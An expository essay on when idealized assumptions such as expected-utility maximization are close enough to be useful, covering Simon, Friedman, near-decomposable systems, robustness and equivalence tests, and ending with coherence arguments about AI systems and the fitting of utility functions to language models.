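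Simon found that most people follow expected-utility theory when the gambles are simple and transparent enough, but he wrote that "the smallest departures from this simplicity" lead many or most subjects to behave in ways the theory cannot explain. If that is literally true, behaviour does not change continuously with the complexity of the problem, and an economist could not extend a result from very simple choices to slightly harder ones. But Simon does not say there how much the subjects lost. Cochrane's calculations about consumers showed that people can clearly violate a theory and lose only a few cents.

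Simon expected substantive rationality only where the situation is simple enough for people to understand it. He also allowed that the standard theory might work for economies that are fairly stable and close to a competitive equilibrium, if uncertainty and attempts to outguess rivals play little part.

Stable conditions matter because firms learn. Suppose that each year a firm closes half the gap between its price and the best price. If it starts $1 below the best price and that price never changes, after ten years it is about a tenth of a cent below. If the best price rises by $1 a year, the firm stays $1 behind. Simon reported that several behavioural theories of the firm predict that firms would approach maximum profit if conditions stayed the same for long enough, but generally assume that conditions change too much for this to happen.

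In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996; first edition 1969) explains why the limits are easy to miss. Under normal traffic, a bridge behaves as a smooth, level surface, and we learn about the strength of its materials only when we overload it. Similarly, watching an electric motor reverse quickly enough for its task doesn't tell us how fast it could reverse. The satisficer choosing among three flats would also look like a maximizer, and an observer would learn about the standard of 90 only if there were more flats to choose from. A record of successful predictions in easy conditions is therefore weak evidence that predictions will succeed in hard ones.

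Simon also partly agreed with Friedman in the book. He wrote that economists can often use a firm's goal and environment to predict how it will change its prices after a sales tax, with few assumptions about how it decides. Yet in his earlier reply to Friedman, he had used taxes as an example of a subject where predictions depend on the truth of X and Y. The two remarks are compatible if firms can work out how to respond to some taxes but not others. Economists would then need to know which taxes firms can work out.

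### Counting the cost of search

Many economists see satisficing as maximization with one more cost included. In 1961 Stigler, who had worked on the diet problem, proposed that buyers search until one more inquiry would cost as much as they expect to gain from it.

The flat-hunter can follow the same rule. If the best flat so far scores 90, the next one has a 10% chance of being better, and flats that beat 90 do so by 5 points on average. The expected gain from viewing it is therefore half a point. If the time and trouble of a viewing are also worth half a point, 90 is exactly the right standard. In the market with 100 flats, the satisficer then nets 90 points on average, while the person who views them all nets 49.

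Simon knew about this result. In 1956 he had shown the same equivalence for selling a house. He allowed that, in the long run, adjusting one's aspirations to experience might amount to optimal choice once search costs are included. But he objected that the optimal standard is itself hard to calculate. The flat-hunter must know how many points each viewing deducts and the range of scores to arrive at 90. If the flats score only between 0 and 80, a flat-hunter who keeps to 90 will view all 100 and net about 29 points. The best standard in that market is 71, which nets about 71. A satisficer who lowers the standard after repeated disappointments can avoid much of this loss without knowing the range in advance.

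An optimizer could also learn about the range from each viewing, but that requires a harder calculation. Simon complained that such theories "simply magnify and multiply" computation instead of relieving people of it, because people must now also decide how much computing is worthwhile. That decision itself takes some computing, and so on without end.

The regress is harmless if the stakes shrink quickly enough. Suppose a bad choice can cost someone $100, a bad decision about how long to consider it can cost $10, and a bad decision about how long to consider *that* can cost $1. Someone who settles the last question by habit then loses little. This is like a long argument in which every step reduces the errors. But the stakes may not shrink, and deciding how to think about a problem can take longer than solving it.

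In 1976 Simon granted that one can formally describe satisficing as optimization by adding a cost of computation. But he maintained that this changes the task from identifying the best action to devising a workable procedure.

In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths accept this new task but keep the idea of an optimum. They propose looking for the best procedure that a mind with given limits could use, and comparing it with what people do. For example, people who estimate an unfamiliar number often start from a figure they have just seen and adjust it too little. This can be the best use of their effort if each further adjustment improves the estimate less than the one before.

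This approach can escape the regress because the researcher, not the person, solves the optimization problem. The person only needs a good procedure, perhaps from evolution or learning. But this replaces the claim that people act as if they maximized with the claim that their procedures are close to the best available, and a researcher who relies on the new claim needs evidence for it, just as Friedman did for the old one. The result also depends on which limits and costs the researcher assumes, and a researcher with enough freedom to choose them could make almost any behaviour optimal.

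### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon had no error bound for failures of rationality, but he helped prove the sort of result his principle requires for a different kind of simplification. The result concerns what Simon called nearly decomposable systems, whose parts form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Ando and Simon (1961) showed in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* when one can ignore the weak connections.

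*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon 1962) summarizes the result in two propositions. In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run, it depends on them only through their overall state. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room will be almost equally warm after several hours, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the temperature will be nearly the same throughout the building.

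The errors are easy to calculate in a smaller example, with four rooms in two pairs. The rooms in the warm pair start at 30° and 20°, averaging 25°, and those in the cold pair start at 10° and 0°, averaging 5°. In each step, the gap between the two rooms of a pair shrinks by 80%, while the gap between the averages of the pairs shrinks by 2%. A model that treats the pairs as isolated predicts that the rooms will settle at 25° and 5° and stay there.

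| Steps | Average of warm pair | Average of cold pair | Share of the original 20° gap that the isolated model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.0° | 6.0° | 10% |
| 20 | 21.7° | 8.3° | 33% |
| 100 | 16.3° | 13.7° | 87% |

After five steps, the rooms within each pair differ by less than a hundredth of a degree, as the isolated model predicts, and the model is only 1° off for each pair. After 100 steps, the model is almost 9° off. The leak between the pairs is the same size throughout, so the same approximation gives good short-run predictions and bad long-run ones.

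If the gap between the pairs shrinks by a fraction c in each step, the share of it that the isolated model misses after T steps is

1 − (1 − c)ᵀ ≤ c × T

This is a usable bound of the kind Simon needed against Friedman, with L as the number of steps. With c = 2%, it guarantees an error of at most 10% after five steps, but after 100 steps the bound is 200%, which guarantees nothing useful. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% after 100 steps would require a leak of about 0.1% per step.

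A second simplified model, with the opposite strengths, ignores the differences within each pair and tracks only one temperature per pair. Its error for every room is 5° at the start but falls to within a hundredth of a degree after five steps, and the model remains accurate afterward. Ando and Simon combined the two kinds of model, representing a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent groups plus an aggregate system with one variable for each group.

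For any fixed number of steps, the error from treating the pairs as isolated goes to zero as the leak does. But any leak, however small, eventually brings the pairs to the same temperature.

In *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, Courtois (1975) worked out how accurate the Ando–Simon method is for systems that involve chance. The accuracy depends on the strongest connection between groups, on conditioning (roughly, how much the solution reacts to small changes in the data, as with the two receipts for flour and sugar), and on how far each group is from splitting into smaller groups. The rooms illustrate the last factor. If the gap within each pair shrank by only 4% a step, 13% of it would remain after 50 steps, while the gap between the pairs would have shrunk by 64%. The rooms in each pair would not come close to a common temperature before the leak between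 the pairs became important, so the isolated model would never work well.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but common in the actual world. He explained this with a story about two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, one watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart. The other builds stable units of ten parts and combines them into larger units, so he loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part, the first needs about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Complex things that form from stable units should therefore appear much sooner than those that do not. Simon admitted that complex systems without this structure might also exist but be too hard for us to notice or understand. If so, the systems that scientists have described would give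 too favourable an impression of how often the approximation works.

Simon believed that economies are nearly decomposable, because the price of a good usually depends strongly on only a few other goods and on some overall quantities, such as the average price level. Economists rely on this when they study one market while holding the others fixed. He made an exception for consumer spending, which has strong links to most industries. A model that isolates the bread market may therefore work well for a change in the price of flour, but less well for a recession that reduces everyone's income.

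In *How to Design Galilean Fall Experiments in Economics*, the historian of economics Marcel Boumans (2003) compares Simon's work on these systems with Friedman's essay and with a 1944 study by the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo. All three started from the economist Alfred Marshall's practice of studying one part of the economy at a time while assuming that everything else stays the same. They replaced that assumption by asking which outside influences are negligible, for which phenomena and for how long. On this reading, Friedman and Simon were working on the same problem. For the rooms, Ando and Simon's theory shows how long the outside influences are negligible before anyone has checked the model's predictions, whereas Friedman would have found this out by comparing those predictions with the thermometers.

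## How to tell whether an assumption is close enough

Ando and Simon could calculate how long the leak between the rooms stays negligible because they knew the equations for the temperatures. Economists rarely know the true equations of a market. To judge whether an assumption is close enough, they can change it and see what happens to the prediction, make the model more realistic, or measure the gap between the assumption and the facts. Friedman proposed looking only at the predictions instead.

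### Changing an assumption to see what moves

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), the economist Robert Solow accepted that all theory depends on assumptions that are "not quite true". He called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and held that crucial assumptions must be reasonably realistic. A small error in a crucial assumption can cause a large error in the conclusions, so economists can look for crucial assumptions by changing each assumption a little and recalculating.

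Solow was criticizing Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar's growth model, which assumes that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions, such as one truck for each driver. Suppose that every dollar of yearly output needs $4 of capital, and that people save 12% of output and invest it. Capital then grows by 3% a year. If the number of workers also grows by 3%, there is always enough equipment. But if people save only 11%, capital grows by 2.75%, and after 50 years 11% of workers have no equipment and so no job, a share that keeps rising.

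Now suppose firms can use less capital per worker when capital is scarce. In a standard version of this model, 1% more capital raises output by a third of 1%. Everyone stays employed, and the fall in saving eventually lowers output per worker by about 4%. The prediction of mass unemployment therefore comes from the assumption of fixed proportions.

Some later growth theories relied on a different crucial assumption, that doubling a country's capital exactly doubles its output. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, called this "very nonrobust". Suppose people invest a constant share of output and capital starts out growing by 3% a year. If doubling capital doubles output, capital keeps growing at 3% forever. If it multiplies output by only 1.93, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero. If it multiplies output by 2.07, capital becomes infinite after about 670 years.

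Changing one assumption at a time can miss problems that appear only when two change together. In the earlier café example, if a tenth of the cafés overprice and the others do not react, the average price rises by only 10 cents. If the cafés react strongly but all start at the correct price, the average does not change. Together, the two changes raise the average by 53 cents.

### Approximations and caricatures

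The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian describe what such checks are supposed to establish. Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, start from a tolerance ε for the prediction. An economist who uses a model as an approximation assumes that there is some tolerance δ for which two things are true:

- The model's assumptions are correct to within δ in the case at hand.
- In every situation to which the model could apply, assumptions that are correct to within δ give predictions that are correct to within ε.

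They agree with Friedman that nobody can say how realistic assumptions must be without considering the predictions. But they think assumptions can still be held to a standard, because the error allowed in the prediction determines how accurate the assumptions must be. Their condition is stricter than continuity, since the same δ has to work in every situation. The repeated prisoner's dilemma fails it unless the economist limits the number of rounds, because less doubt is enough to overturn the prediction as the game gets longer.

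Gibbard and Varian add that some models, which they call caricatures, are not meant as approximations. These models deliberately distort the world to bring out one feature of it. For example, the economist Michael Spence wanted to study how a college degree can raise people's pay just by showing employers that they are able, so he began with a model in which education does not make workers more productive. He did not think this was even roughly true, but it let him separate the effect of showing ability from the effect of learning.

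An economist can test a caricature by replacing it with a very different one. In one model, shoppers either pay to find out which shop is cheapest or choose a shop at random. If the model's conclusions also hold when shoppers visit two shops each or ask their friends, they probably do not depend on exactly how people search. Gibbard and Varian suspect that much of what economics can explain likewise does not depend on the exact details of how people behave.

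The main objection to all these checks is that researchers try only the variations they know how to model. If every version of the shopping model assumes that shops maximize profit, their agreement is no evidence about shops that do not. *Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan, 2019) discusses assumptions that economists make mainly to be able to solve the equations. One is that the values people place on a good follow a continuous probability distribution. An economist can replace this with a distribution over a few separate values, but people may not form their valuations by drawing from a distribution at all. If they do not, the two models could agree and both be wrong.

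### Making the model more realistic

The philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed checking whether a more realistic model predicts better. Liu gives a formal version of this test in *Confirming Idealized Theories and Scientific Realism*. A theory gains support if its predictions get closer to the observed result as its idealizations become more realistic, because the improvement suggests that the remaining error comes from the idealizations. If the predictions do not improve, the theory itself may be wrong.

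Laymon's *Applying Idealized Scientific Theories to Engineering* (1989) describes how physicists corrected pendulums for the effect of air. Suppose a pendulum would swing 86,400 times a day in a vacuum, and its bob is 7,000 times as dense as air. The simplest model ignores the air. A more realistic one includes buoyancy, the upward push of the air on the bob, and predicts that the pendulum loses about 6 swings a day. In 1832 Francis Baily reported that in experiments with spheres an inch and a half across, the real effect was 1.8 times what buoyancy predicts. That would be 11 swings a day for this pendulum, so including buoyancy cuts the error from 11 swings to 5. George Stokes later explained the rest by including the stickiness of the air.

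Liu points out that scientists can also bring the world closer to the model, as Galileo did with falling bodies. Fehr and Tyran did something similar when they had students set prices against computers that made no mistakes.

It is less clear how many refinements have to improve the predictions. A simple model of a gas treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Liu imagines that giving the molecules a size improves the predictions while adding attraction does not. A test may then be too strict if it requires every refinement to help, but too lenient if it requires only some to.

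### Errors that cancel

Laymon recognized the further difficulty that errors can cancel by luck. Suppose an economist predicts that a bakery will sell 300 loaves a day, and it sells 299. The economist has left out two facts whose effects nearly cancel: the baker burns 10 loaves a day, and also underestimates the cost of each loaf by 9 cents and so bakes 9 too many.

| Facts included in the model | Predicted sales | Error |
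|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 | +1 |
| The cost mistake | 309 | +10 |
| The burnt loaves | 290 | −9 |
| Both | 299 | 0 |

Adding only one of the two facts makes the prediction much worse, even though the model becomes more realistic and the economist is right that the baker seeks profit. Anyone who stopped there would wrongly blame the theory. A false theory can also predict well by luck, if a false idealization offsets its error.

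Errors cannot cancel if they all have the same sign. In Laymon's example, no real steam engine can be more efficient than the ideal one, so every loss an engineer accounts for brings the calculated efficiency closer to the real one. An agent's losses from imperfect choices also all have the same sign, so Laymon's test is safer for predicting those losses than for predicting prices or quantities, where errors can go in either direction.

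### The second best

Economists who give policy advice cannot assume that making an economy more like the ideal will improve it. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for full efficiency, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. They called this the general theory of second best.

For example, suppose people will buy Q tonnes of cement at a price of 100 − Q dollars. Each tonne costs $20 to make, and the smoke from making it does $40 of damage. The best output is 40 tonnes, where the last tonne is worth $60 to its buyer and costs society $60. A monopolist that pays nothing for the damage also makes 40 tonnes, because that output earns the most profit.

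| | Output in tonnes | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax on smoke | 40 | $800 |
| Competition, no tax on smoke | 80 | $0 |
| Monopoly, smoke taxed at $40 a tonne | 20 | $600 |
| Competition, smoke taxed at $40 a tonne | 40 | $800 |

The monopolist restricts output by exactly as much as the untaxed smoke would increase it. Breaking up the monopoly alone eliminates the whole gain, while taxing the smoke alone eliminates a quarter of it.

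In an example from Lipsey (2007), *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, a country makes one good, imports two others, and cannot remove its tariff on the first import. That tariff leads people to buy too little of the first import and too much of the home-made good. The government should subsidize the second import if people tend to use it with the first, and tax it even more heavily than the first if they tend to use it with the home-made good. Free trade in the second import would bring the country closer to the ideal of no tariffs, but it is not the best policy in either case.

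The theory concerns which policies are desirable, not what a model predicts, and it is compatible with Simon's principle. If the smoke did only $1 of damage a tonne, competition would produce 80 tonnes when 79 would be best, and society would lose only 50 cents. Continuity guarantees a good result once *all* the departures from the ideal are small enough, but not that shrinking one large departure helps while another remains.

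Wiens (2019) adds that the second-best option may not look like the closest feasible approximation to the ideal. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that this depends on how one describes the options. If the description lists only features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each is always better, the best achievable option may also be the closest to the ideal. In the cement example, competition with untaxed smoke has one flaw and monopoly with untaxed smoke has two, so competition looks closer to the ideal, but it is much further away when measured by the gain to society.

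### Why idealizations are hard to remove

Laymon's test also requires a more realistic model, which economists often do not have. Knuuttila and Morgan argue that economists usually cannot build one by undoing the simplifications one at a time. There may be too many missing factors to list, and factors that are negligible individually can matter together. If twenty factors each change the result by 0.5% in the same direction, together they change it by about 10%.

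Some assumptions are also hard to change because the rest of the model depends on them. If an economist has written the equations so that every market is in equilibrium at once, letting one market adjust slowly may require rewriting the whole model.

In other cases, it is unclear what should replace an assumption. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described an idealized person who knows everything about the present and future. A more realistic person would be ignorant of some things, but the economist would then have to say how people act when they don't know something. Knight distinguished risks, which people can assign probabilities to, from true uncertainty, which they can't. He later remarked that his all-knowing person was really a slot machine with no intelligence. Knuuttila and Morgan conclude that making this person realistic would mean adding the ability to reason, which is a much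 larger task than adding some forecasting errors.

### Testing against a tolerance

A researcher who cannot build a better model may still be able to measure how far an assumption or prediction is from the facts. As Simon complained, an ordinary significance test does not show whether the gap is tolerable, because it shows only whether the data would be surprising if the gap were exactly zero.

Simon overlooked an answer that the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann had published in 1954. Their paper, *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses*, distinguished statistical significance from "material" significance. They adapted the usual tests to check whether a gap is larger than a stated amount. In these tests, the researcher treats the gap as tolerable unless the data show otherwise.

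Equivalence tests reverse the usual burden of proof, so the researcher treats the gap between the assumption and the truth as too large until the data show otherwise. Drug regulators use these tests to decide whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream in nearly the same amount as the original.

When the sample is large, the researcher can calculate a 90% confidence interval as the measured gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the error from measuring only a sample. If the whole interval is within the tolerance, the researcher calls the gap tolerable. When the true gap is too large, this procedure wrongly accepts it at most 5% of the time. The table uses a tolerance of 1% in either direction.

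| Measured gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 3% | 2% | −0.3% to 6.3% | No | Unknown |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.2% to 3.8% | Yes | No |
| 0% | 1% | −1.6% to 1.6% | No | Unknown |

The 0.4% gap is four standard errors from zero, so it is almost certainly real, but it is also almost certainly small enough to ignore. The 3% gap, with a standard error of 2%, could easily be due to chance, but it could also be as large as 6%, so the researcher cannot call it tolerable. Someone who judged an assumption close enough only if its gap was not significant would get both cases wrong.

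In the last row, the model fits the sample perfectly, but the sample is too small to rule out a gap of more than 1%. Collecting more data would help, but cutting a standard error from 2% to 0.5% takes 16 times as many observations.

The method's weakness is that it does not supply the tolerance. Suppose a survey finds that bakers underestimate their costs by an average of 4 cents a loaf, with a standard error of 1 cent, so the interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.6 cents. An economist wants to predict average output to within 10 loaves. If each dollar of error changes output by 100 loaves, the economist can tolerate an error of 10 cents, and the assumption passes. If each dollar changes output by 1,000 loaves, the economist can tolerate only 1 cent, and the same survey shows that the assumption is not close enough. A researcher who does not know how much an error in the assumption changes the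 prediction can choose a tolerance after seeing the data and make almost any assumption pass.

### Carrying an approximation to a new case

Friedman avoided this difficulty by comparing predictions directly with results. His method works well for cases similar to those already observed. If a model has predicted the price of bread accurately for twenty years and nothing important has changed, we have good reason to trust it for next year, whatever its assumptions.

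The method is much weaker for new kinds of cases. Gibbard and Varian object that economists often use models to predict what will happen when conditions change, and that nobody could trust such predictions without believing that their accuracy is connected to the accuracy of the assumptions. Hausman points out that a broken air conditioner hardly matters to a car's performance in Alaska, so someone who had driven the car only there would not learn how it performs in a desert. Similarly, he thinks assuming that goods are infinitely divisible is harmless when studying the grain market. The assumption would matter more for a shipyard whose calculated best output is two and a half ships a year.

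The philosopher Brian Weatherson, who wrote the Crooked Timber post on idealizations, illustrates the point with gases. Boyle's law says that the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays roughly constant at constant temperature. Physicists can derive it from a model in which molecules hit the walls of their container but never one another. Real molecules in air collide billions of times a second, which barely affects the law but greatly slows the spread of a gas. Molecules in air move at about 500 metres a second, so without collisions, a smell would cross a metre of still air in about two thousandths of a second. With collisions, it takes hours. Correct predictions of pressure, however many, would not have shown a physicist that the model gets the speed of spreading wrong.

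Engineers often deal with the problem by staying close to designs that have worked. Laymon describes how the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State departed from this practice. Other long suspension bridges were between 1/14 and 1/47 as wide as their spans, but this one was only 1/72 as wide. It was also unusually flexible. One reviewer recommended making it wider, but a group of consultants wrote that its narrowness "should give no concern". The designers had allowed for the sideways push of winds well over 100 miles an hour, but they had ignored the wind's lifting force, as engineers generally did, because it was small compared with the weight of the bridge. In 1940 that force set the roadway twisting in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, and the bridge collapsed.

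Weatherson concluded that, on Friedman's view, economists would have to test every prediction. One reader, Bob McGrew, replied that they can rely on an idealization in a new case if they know why it worked in the old one and the same reason still applies. Collisions between gas molecules do not affect Boyle's law much because they hardly change the average number of molecules that hit the walls. A physicist can therefore ignore these collisions in other calculations that depend on that average, but not when calculating how a gas spreads. Weatherson agreed that the inference is better when the two cases are closely related, but thought that Friedman had not limited himself to such cases.

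The pendulum experiments support McGrew. Baily's factor of 1.8 applied only to spheres of one size, and he found no simple pattern for cylinders. The astronomer George Airy then suggested that a pendulum behaves as if some air sticks to it and adds to the moving mass. This was not literally true, but physicists could use it with Baily's results to predict the motion of pendulums made of several parts. Stokes's more realistic explanation showed that the correction also depends on how widely the pendulum swings, which the experiments had not revealed.

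Friedman's hypothesis that competition reduces discrimination in hiring needs the same kind of support. If profit maximization predicts prices well because competition ruins firms that give up too much profit, competition should also ruin employers who turn away good workers out of prejudice. But if customers will pay more to be served by people of their own race, discrimination can be profitable, and competition will not remove it. Economists can find out whether customers have this preference, but they can't do so by testing how well the model predicts cigarette prices.

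## What it means for an AI system to be roughly an expected-utility maximizer

Many predictions about advanced AI assume that it will maximize expected utility. Real systems make mistakes, so these predictions depend on Simon's principle, by which a system close enough to maximizing should behave roughly as they describe. But to rely on the principle, one has to say what "close" means for a machine whose goals nobody wrote down.

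### Why an AI system might approach maximization

The usual argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values and get nothing in return. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. This person would pay a penny to swap an apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple, and would end up with an apple again but three pennies poorer. Some writers infer that an advanced AI system must maximize expected utility, because it would not let this happen.

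The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems these writers cite do not show this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. None of the axioms mentions losses. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

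Suppose a booking system has no preference between a $400 flight and a train journey, and would still have none if the flight cost $401. If it were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make it prefer the train. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, so it is not an expected-utility maximizer. It could waste a dollar by swapping the $400 flight for the train and then the train for the $401 flight, but its preferences don't force it to. Thornley points out that such an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it turned down earlier. So an agent can avoid this kind of waste without being a maximizer.

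AI Impacts makes the weaker claim that advanced AI will face some pressure to become more coherent. For this pressure to change a system from within, the system must be able to notice the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make fixing it a priority, treat that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. AI Impacts does not estimate how strong the pressure is, and allows that it may often be too weak to matter.

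### Every behaviour maximizes something

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that some utility function fits any behaviour whatsoever. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Any system maximizes some utility function, because we can always define one that gives the highest score to whatever the system does at each step. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches, which maximizes a utility function that rewards those twitches. "This system roughly maximizes some utility function" is therefore true of every system, and no prediction follows from it.

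The claim rules out some behavior only if the utility functions are restricted. Afriat's index, for example, restricts them to functions that depend on the goods in the basket and increase with the amount of each. Without this restriction, a function that favors pears in week 1 and apples in week 2 could explain the fruit shopper's choices.

There is no agreed restriction on what an AI system's preferences may depend on. *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...*, an online post about utility maximizers, considers someone who prefers to hold a red apple at odd hours and a green one at even hours. A trader could profit from this person every hour, but that shows irrationality only if preferences may not depend on the time of day. One reader commented that restaurants do not exploit their customers by repeatedly selling them food, though the customers want it only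 at some times.

We could also consider only simple utility functions. Shah expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually pursue goals in the ordinary sense, because the function would have to be fairly simple. But simplicity alone does not make a goal more rational. To use an example from the post on utility maximizers, wanting coins with the greatest total value is no more or less rational than wanting coins with the greatest total size.

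The post also compares two chess programs, Deep Blue and Stockfish. If each program's utility function is just a table of the moves it prefers in every position, both are perfect maximizers. If the utility function is about winning, the stronger program is closer to maximizing it. Only the second description helps predict who will win a game. The restriction on utility functions therefore has to suit the prediction, as the choice of quantities had to for Miller's two theories of prices.

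### Three measures and one booking system

Suppose the booking system buys tickets that cost around $400 for a company that wants only the cheapest seat. The system takes the cheaper of two fares if they differ by more than $1, and whichever is listed first if they differ by less. Suppose 60% of the pairs it sees differ by less than $1.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss by the company's standard | Less than $1 a ticket, or about 0.25% |
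| Choices that reverse when the order of the list reverses | 60% |
| Choices that change from one day to the next if the list stays the same | None |

The system is nearly a perfect maximizer by the first measure but a poor one by the second. An accountant who assumes that the system always finds the cheapest fare will predict the travel budget to within 0.25%. An airline that predicts its own sales from the same assumption could be badly wrong, because a rival can win most of the bookings by getting its flights to the top of the list.

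We can measure the loss in expected utility only against a fixed utility function. This is fine for a tool with a known job, but it is a problem if the system may have goals nobody intended. Behavior that looks like a loss by the company's standard might serve one of those goals.

The other two measures do not require anyone to know the system's goal. The post on utility maximizers favours combining them, so that a system is close to a maximizer if its preferences stay the same over time and under small, arbitrary changes to the situation. This would count against the booking system, whose choices depend on the order of a list. But the twitching robot would pass, since it twitches constantly, however one describes the situation to it. Stability helps predict a system's behaviour, but it does not show that the system is trying to achieve anything.

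### Whether a small inconsistency spreads

Grace worries that a slightly incoherent agent may be committed to valuing anything at any amount. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It would then be willing to swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1. By repeating such swaps, it could move between any two sums of money without making a trade it objects to. If it also values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples to the agent. Grace compares this to a contradiction in logic, from which every statement follows. She adds that the agent has no obvious reason to become coherent, since it found each swap that lost it money acceptable.

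Something similar can happen to the booking system. Suppose it holds a $400 ticket and a seller offers to exchange it for an identical one at $400.80, with the new ticket first in the list. The system accepts because the fares differ by less than $1. After 100 such exchanges, each adding 80 cents, it has paid $480, though it would have refused to exchange the $400 ticket directly for the $480 one. Limiting the loss from each choice therefore doesn't limit the total loss over a long series of choices.

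The inconsistency can stay limited to similar options, however, if the agent does not assume that a series of acceptable swaps is acceptable overall. Suppose the booking system remembers the cheapest ticket it has held and compares every offer with that one. It will accept the ticket at $400.80 but refuse the next at $401.60, so it can never lose more than $1. Its preferences are still inconsistent among fares within a dollar of each other. Grace herself noted that slightly incoherent people do not seem to value everything equally, and thought it might be possible for incoherence to affect only a limited range of preferences.

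AI Impacts also suggests that an agent's original preferences would probably be a fair guide to the ones it would have if it became more coherent. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated wish, such as to ride a dolphin. This is a plausible guess about how such systems would develop, but it has not been proved.

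A separate question is whether becoming less incoherent brings part of the benefit of full coherence. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel studied this for beliefs. Suppose the booking system gives a 60% probability to a flight being late and also 60% to its being on time. It would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the flight is late and 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it is on time, so it is certain to lose 20 cents. If it lowers both probabilities to 55%, its certain loss falls to 10 cents. Its beliefs also become more accurate, since the sum of its squared errors falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether or not the flight is late.

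But some ways of becoming coherent make beliefs less accurate. If the system instead moves to 90% for late and 10% for on time, bets can no longer guarantee it a loss, but its squared error rises to 1.62 if the flight is on time. De Bona and Staffel showed that, for suitable measures of incoherence and inaccuracy, certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy. So partial coherence can bring part of the benefit, but a developer who knows only that a system has become less incoherent cannot conclude that its beliefs are more accurate. Their result is about probabilities and does not automatically extend to preferences.

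### Two accounts of the same agent

Even if we knew everything an agent does, we might not know in what sense it is nearly rational. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner notices that the menu has Lanzhou noodles, a less tasty version of the Xi'an noodles, and switches to the Xi'an noodles. Noticing the Lanzhou noodles has reversed the diner's choice between the other two dishes, which should not happen if each dish has a fixed value.

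Aronowitz compares two explanations. In the first, the diner has fixed, consistent preferences but can observe them only through noise, and the worse noodles provide a hint that the Xi'an noodles are good. In the second, the diner has no hidden preferences behind the noise, and preferences are just the tendency to produce one judgment or another in a given situation. Both explanations use the same equations and imply the same choices. But in the first, the choices don't always reflect the diner's consistent preferences, while in the second they always reflect preferences that don't form a consistent ranking.

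Aronowitz sees no obvious way to weigh one kind of consistency against the other, so it is hard to choose between the explanations by asking which puts the diner closer to perfect rationality. Evidence about the brain would not easily settle the choice either, because decision theory does not specify what a preference would look like inside an agent. She hopes there is a solution but does not offer one.

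This matters for claims about what an AI system "really" values underneath its inconsistent answers, but not for predicting the diner's order, since the two models give the same answer. Researchers who describe a language model's choices as a fixed utility plus noise use the first kind of explanation, and a good fit does not rule out the second.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

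In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utilities in this way to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%," and required each model to pick the preferred outcome from each of many pairs. They presented every pair in both orders and combined the answers.

In their statistical model, each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability that a language model prefers x to y is then

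Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as the language models got larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would form cycles 25% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

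These results show that the answers are far from random, but a lack of cycles is a weak test of whether a model has values. A program that always chose the outcome whose description came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle. The open-ended questions are a better test because they require a different kind of answer, and the best models still departed from their fitted utilities on up to 40% of them.

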